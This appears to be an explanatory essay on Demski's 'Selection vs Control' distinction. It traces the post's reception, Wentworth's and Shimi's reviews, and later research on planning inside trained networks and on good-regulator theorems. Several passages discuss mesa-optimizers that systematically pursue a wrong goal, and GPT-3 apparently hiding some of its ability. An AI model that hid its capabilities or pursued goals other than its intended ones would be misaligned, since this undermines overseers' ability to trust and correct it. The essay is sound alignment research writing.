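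Demski also gave a serious argument against his own broad definition. If a network learns a bad habit because it happened to work in training, there is little reason to expect it to learn a second one that serves the same wrong goal, unless it represents that goal somewhere and derives its strategies from it. If this is right, a network has to represent its objective explicitly to be systematically misaligned, though it doesn't have to search. The argument didn't persuade Demski to give up mesa-control as the general thing to prevent, but he allowed that a successful theory might start from explicit goals. Requiring an explicit goal seems to me the best of the definitions he considered. It includes the missile and leaves out the bottle cap, and unlike "competent policy" it helps explain why a system's mistakes would all serve the same wrong goal.

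He also suggested a test for GPT-3, which he thought was almost certainly hiding some of its ability. For instance, it would continue a misspelled prompt with more spelling mistakes. Researchers could train a second model to predict which answers people upvote on question-and-answer sites, then use its predictions to fine-tune GPT-3. Demski thought that the better this worked, the more reason there was to think GPT-3 had been close to an inner optimizer all along, even though most people would take better answers as good news for alignment. He thought people should be very worried if GPT-3 became a human-level conversation partner this way.

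Companies have since used human ratings to turn language models into fluent conversation partners, so the pessimistic end of Demski's scale no longer looks far-fetched. But the test can't distinguish a model that pursues a goal from one that only contains more information than its outputs reveal. Demski acknowledged this gap and credited the researcher Ajeya Cotra with an example of the second kind, image classifiers. He also pointed out that GPT-3's training had rewarded it for imitating people, including their mistakes, so the fault could lie in the objective its programmers chose.

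### Looking for search inside trained networks

None of these arguments established whether trained networks search internally. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 series about when training might produce an optimizer, explains that this was hard to find out because researchers had only a limited ability to interpret neural networks and no general, precise definition of "optimizer". The series also suggested that producing mesa-optimization in a system of the time would probably require an artificial setup.

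Some of the best evidence now comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays levels with four boxes and four targets. The network has a memory and does three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

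The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that detect particular information in a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted which way a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the level. The researchers then altered the internal activity to represent a different plan, and could make the network follow it. This matters because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. The plans emerged in training around the time the network began to benefit from extra computation before its first move. Bush and colleagues thought the planning closely resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

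Further work on Sokoban networks found that some of the weights encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world-model. If a planned path runs into an obstacle, the network removes the last few steps, and a different path can replace them. One network learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute and improved its results.

Related evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. The network seems to look ahead even without the search. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe of the network could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

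A Sokoban network that can drop part of a plan before acting on it is doing something close to selection, inside a controller that can't undo its pushes. Demski's chess program has the same structure, but the Sokoban network learned its search through training. The network resembles simulated annealing less closely, because it revises parts of a plan instead of building and scoring one complete solution after another. It probably belongs near heuristic search on the scale in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. Its behavior is good evidence against the idea that networks without built-in search can only learn fixed habits.

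The Sokoban results are much weaker evidence about control. A probe for plans will find nothing in even an effective missile-like controller, so a negative result would not show that a network is safe. The results also don't test Mikulik's argument that systems that search keep pursuing a wrong goal more reliably than other systems do. Testing it would require two agents that had both learned the goal of collecting keys instead of opening chests, one that plans and one that doesn't, and seeing which still went after the keys in levels unlike any from training.

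## How the 2019 LessWrong Review judged the post

In December 2020 LessWrong's users began to reassess the site's posts from 2019. *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, which announced the exercise, argued for waiting about a year because by then readers are no longer caught up in the excitement over a new post but can still remember how it affected them. Users who had registered before 2019 spent two weeks nominating posts. Posts with at least two nominations went on to four weeks of written reviews, and those with at least one review went to a vote in January 2021. AI Alignment Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review* shows two nominations for Demski's post, the minimum, and two reviews.

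Each voter had 500 points to divide among the posts. The vote was quadratic, so doubling the strength of a vote took roughly four times as many points. *2019 Review*, the post with the results, reports 88 voters and 116 posts. The organisers gave most weight to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, which users earn when others upvote them. This group ranked "Selection vs Control" 11th and the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization" second.

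One commenter wished everyone knew what the votes were supposed to show, for instance whether people should vote for posts they currently agree with. The announcement had asked reviewers whether a post had been useful and whether it was sound, and some voters clearly judged the two separately. A reviewer argued that Scott Alexander's post on the book *The Secret of Our Success* relied on cherry-picked anecdotes, some of which didn't check out. Nobody rebutted this, but the post still came fourth. When an organiser asked around, a few people said they agreed with some of the criticism but had voted for the post because it gave them an important way of looking at the world.

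The post's 11th place is therefore decent evidence that a few dozen experienced users still found Demski's distinction useful after a year and a half, but it is hardly evidence that the distinction is correct, or even well defined. The organisers saw little correlation between the vote's results and the posts' karma, so the vote measured something other than initial popularity.

The post then appeared in *The Engines of Cognition* (2021), a set of four small volumes of LessWrong essays. *Book Launch* lists it in "Modularity", the volume about when and why complex systems become modular. "Risks from Learned Optimization" is in a different volume, "Incentives". The editors chose from the posts that had done best in the vote, so inclusion in the book adds little to the vote result as a judgement of the post.

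### Wentworth's puzzle piece

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of agents, wrote one of the two reviews. He recommended keeping a list of one or two dozen ideas that seem to belong in a full theory, even if it isn't yet clear how, and returning to them as one's thinking changes. He returned to Demski's distinction every three or four months. He wrote that it had "not yet had its time" but that he expected it would, and he made some guesses about how it might fit.

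Wentworth's main guess was that selection and control have different type signatures, a programming term for the kinds of things a function takes in and returns. He described selection as optimizing the values of variables in a model, which may or may not correspond to anything real, and control as optimizing things in the controller's environment. A thermostat, for example, can control the temperature a few minutes from now without any model of what it will be. Wentworth thought human values were on the selection side because people care about variables in their own models of the world. A parent who wants a child to be happy never observes the happiness directly and has to infer it.

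This builds on Demski's hunch that the difference was close to map versus territory. *Control vs Selection* later gave selection a similar connotation, that its work can happen in the optimizer's mind. But Wentworth's version is narrower than Demski's. Under Wentworth's wording, evolution looks like a controller because it compares real organisms and has no model, whereas Demski thought it was obviously selection.

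Wentworth also applied the types to mesa-optimization, where an outer process produces an inner one and each can be a selector or a controller. Reinforcement learning, which he counted as control, can produce a selector such as a utility maximizer. A human designer is a selector and can build a controller such as a thermostat. The two processes can also be the same type, whether or not they share a model and objective.

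The mixed cases make it hard to apply the idea of inner alignment, which means that the inner objective matches the outer one. If a homeowner uses a thermostat to keep the family comfortable, comfort is a variable in the homeowner's model, but the thermostat may have no model at all. In that case, it contains nothing to compare with the homeowner's idea of comfort, and one can only check whether the family ends up comfortable.

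The claim that reinforcement learning is control fits poorly with *Selection vs Control*, where Demski says that people often use reinforcement learning offline, which brings the training closer to selection. Wentworth's criterion doesn't settle whether the claim is right either. If engineers train a walking robot in a simulator, the simulator is an environment for the algorithm but a model for the engineers. Some reinforcement-learning systems also learn a model and plan with it. "Control" describes the problem the field set out to solve, but only some of what people now do with its methods.

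### What the Good Regulator Theorem proves

In his last and most ambitious guess, Wentworth wrote that the Good Regulator Theorem "roughly says" that the optimal controllers for a problem always include a selector, although others may not be selectors. If so, selection and control would be mathematically linked.

The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They claimed to show that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

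*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a setup with three variables: the state of the system, the regulator's action, and an output that depends on both. The regulator sees the state and tries to make the output as predictable as possible, that is, to minimize its entropy. On this measure, a room that is always at 40 °C is as well regulated as one that is always at 20 °C. The theorem establishes that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same state with the same action.

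Suppose it can be 10, 20 or 30 °C outside, and a device can warm a room by 10 degrees, leave it alone, or cool it by 10 degrees. The best rule is to warm the room at 10, do nothing at 20, and cool it at 30, which always keeps the room at 20 °C. If the device had a second warming button that worked exactly like the first, and tossed a coin to choose between them on cold days, the room would still always be at 20 °C, but the action would no longer depend only on the weather. The theorem rules out such a device only because it is needlessly complicated.

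Conant and Ashby's result requires no more of a "model" than the three-line rule. The rule need not preserve the differences between states. If one setting of the device worked for two kinds of weather, nobody could tell from the setting which kind it was. Wentworth himself soon criticized the paper in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He wrote that its title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He argued that the paper's claim is false if a model is something that reconstructs a system's variables from information about them.

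So the theorem doesn't support the inference in his review. A rule that maps weather to settings doesn't list options or compare them. Even a much richer model would not be enough, because a controller can have a world-model without searching it, as Demski's guided missile does.

The conclusion may still be true, for a less interesting reason. Only 27 rules can assign one of three settings to each of three temperatures. A device that knew how the room worked could compare all 27 and follow the best, behaving exactly like the device with the three-line rule. With enough knowledge and computation, a search could replace many optimal controllers and output the same actions. This argument doesn't require a theorem about regulators, and it doesn't show that training or evolution would favour the searching version.

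A commenter who had studied numerical optimization and control systems raised a more general form of this problem. They were pleased to see the distinction reach the Alignment Forum but had become more confused about what a system's internal structure implies about its behaviour. A robot built around one mental strategy can emulate a robot built around another, and neural networks can approximate very different functions with the same simple parts. The commenter therefore thought the distinction was useful for broadening people's expectations, because someone who thinks only of selection, or only of control, will overlook some possible systems. They didn't think it was useful for narrowing those expectations, because knowing which kind a system is doesn't help much in predicting what it will do.

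The comment was probably one of the post's two nominations, since the two reviews are Wentworth's and Adam Shimi's. It also sets a useful standard for later work: a theory that successfully incorporates Demski's distinction should rule out some behaviour.

### Shimi's internal and external optimization

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, always pointed to Demski's distinction when discussing optimization but did not use it himself. In *adamShimi's 2019 Reviews*, he preferred to contrast internal optimization, a search inside a system that is roughly Demski's selection, with external optimization, in which a system behaves as though it were optimizing something. Demski reached the contrast between internal structure and behaviour only near the end of his post. Shimi thought this contrast mattered more than Demski's initial definitions, which he saw as constrained by their origin in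 Yudkowsky's optimization power.

For external optimization, Shimi used a definition from Alex Flint's "The Ground of Optimization" (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a room with a working thermostat reaches the set temperature whether it starts cold or hot, and returns to it after someone opens a window for a minute. A capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system, because the cap does nothing to bring the water back if someone pours it out. The definition covers the whole system, so it doesn't require separating the agent from its environment.

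It also avoids some of the trouble Demski had measuring control. Instead of asking what would have happened without the thermostat, an observer can start the room at various temperatures and see how the temperature changes. But the observer still has to choose which starting points and disturbances count.

Shimi also claimed that internal optimization is a subset of external optimization, so anything that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. A commenter on the review objected that a search always takes place within an explicit or implicit world-model. If the model is wrong, the system may search successfully for plans without optimizing anything in its environment.

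Shimi answered that his claim probably holds if the search converges. The configuration then includes the program's own variables, which the search reliably moves towards a minimum. Even with an outdated map, a route-planning program optimizes the contents of its own memory. The critic accepted this as a case of redrawing the system's boundary. Redrawing it preserves the subset claim but weakens the notion of external optimization, which was supposed to concern behaviour. If the boundary can shrink to the inside of a computer, an external optimizer need not affect the outside world.

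The critic then raised the case of a solver that doesn't work by repeated steps. To minimize (x − 3)² + 2, a program can take the derivative, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and get x = 3. It makes no initial guess and never moves from a worse answer to a better one. Shimi asked why the computer's starting state couldn't serve as the starting point, since any program takes a computer through a series of states. The critic replied that the starting states might not overlap with the target states, whereas Flint's definition requires the target states to be part of the larger set of starting states.

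One could repair this by including every state that the computer passes through, including the answer. But then a program that adds two and two would also seem to qualify, because it reliably ends in a state that contains 4. Flint's requirement about disturbances is a bigger obstacle. If someone changes a number in memory halfway through gradient descent, the program will usually continue from the new value and still find the minimum, but a change halfway through the algebra will usually lead to a wrong answer. The solver would then count as an internal optimizer but not an external one, so the subset claim would fail.

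Shimi had a different worry about Flint's definition. He didn't know how much smaller the target had to be. If a system can be in 1,024 states and avoids only one of them, is it optimizing? He suggested comparing the sizes of the two sets to get a kind of optimizing power. With Yudkowsky's formula and equal weights, avoiding one state in 1,024 would count as about 0.0014 bits of optimization. Flint's definition therefore leads back to a measure much like the one Demski started from, and to the problem of how to weight the possibilities.

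### Looking for the missing theory

Wentworth tried his own version of the distinction in June 2021, in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile. They can put two rocks on a balance, keep the heavier one, and compare it with the next until none are left, which is a search in the territory. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, find the largest number and go back for that rock, which is a search in the map. The spreadsheet method can go wrong if the scale drifts or isn't precise enough, the data get corrupted, or the person picks up the wrong rock. The balance method depends only on the balance working. Wentworth saw the same advantage in feedback controllers, many of which work well even when their designers' model of the system isn't quite right.

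This explains why a controller can succeed with a bad model while a planner often can't, which the original distinction left vague. But Wentworth's two categories divide up the cases differently, so they replace selection and control rather than define them. For example, someone with a balance tries out explicit options and keeps the best, which is selection in Demski's sense, but does it in the territory.

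Shimi liked Wentworth's new version because neither category contains the other, whereas a controller can contain a selection process. But he complained that Wentworth hadn't explained what "search" means, and that Wentworth's description of the two kinds mostly led back to selection and control. David Manheim, who had used Demski's distinction in his posts on over-optimization, thought *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* was a better-written version of what he had been trying to say. He added that most optimization alternates between the model and the world, and that Wentworth had ignored a key feature, the resources each sample requires. For example, an engineer might test thousands of wing designs on a computer, build the best three, and use the results to correct the simulation.

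Mathematical work on regulators has made more definite progress, though on a different question. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth proved that under certain conditions an optimal regulator of minimal size must build a real internal model. The key condition is an information bottleneck, in which the regulator has to store information from its data before it receives one of many possible tasks. A greenhouse computer with only one task could store a single instruction, such as "open the vents". If the task might be saving water, protecting seedlings or preventing mould, it has to store what the data imply about the greenhouse itself. Wentworth compared this to the argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that limited resources can push training towards a mesa-optimizer.

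Jonathan Richens and three colleagues reached a related result in "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025). They proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that a researcher can recover the model from the agent's choices. Roughly, the researcher asks the agent to attempt something 100 times and to choose in advance between two goals, such as succeeding at most 30 times or succeeding more than 30 times. By changing the number until the agent switches goals, the researcher can estimate the chance of success that the agent's behaviour implies. The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better and the goals involve more steps. Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't have to learn such a model.

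This meets the commenter's standard because it rules out an agent that general having no information about how its world works. But neither result shows that the agent searches its model. A sufficiently good missile-like controller, with formulas for every goal, would satisfy the theorem of Richens and his colleagues without comparing any options. Both results concern the step from control to having a model, and leave open the step from having a model to selection. Wentworth had treated these two steps as one in his review.

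*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Demski's suggestion that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simple machines and simulations, have built many systems that do their tasks with apparently no model. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any agent that can perform a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer supplies the interpretation, and in simple cases the beliefs may be trivial. An analyst can therefore always give a consistent version of Demski's view from inside, at least for beliefs, even when the controller is very simple.

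None of this work has given the distinction the settled place in a theory that Wentworth predicted. People still use it to describe things, which is closer to what the 2019 voters rewarded. Posts that link to *Selection vs Control* date from 2019 to February 2026, the latest being "On Goal-Models". Another reader returned to Demski's post while thinking about "slop", or bad media produced in bulk. The reader argued that studios in the 1990s put a great deal of control into a small number of films and programmes, and waited months or years to learn what audiences wanted. On YouTube, people upload huge numbers of finished videos, and an algorithm selects among them using immediate feedback from viewers.
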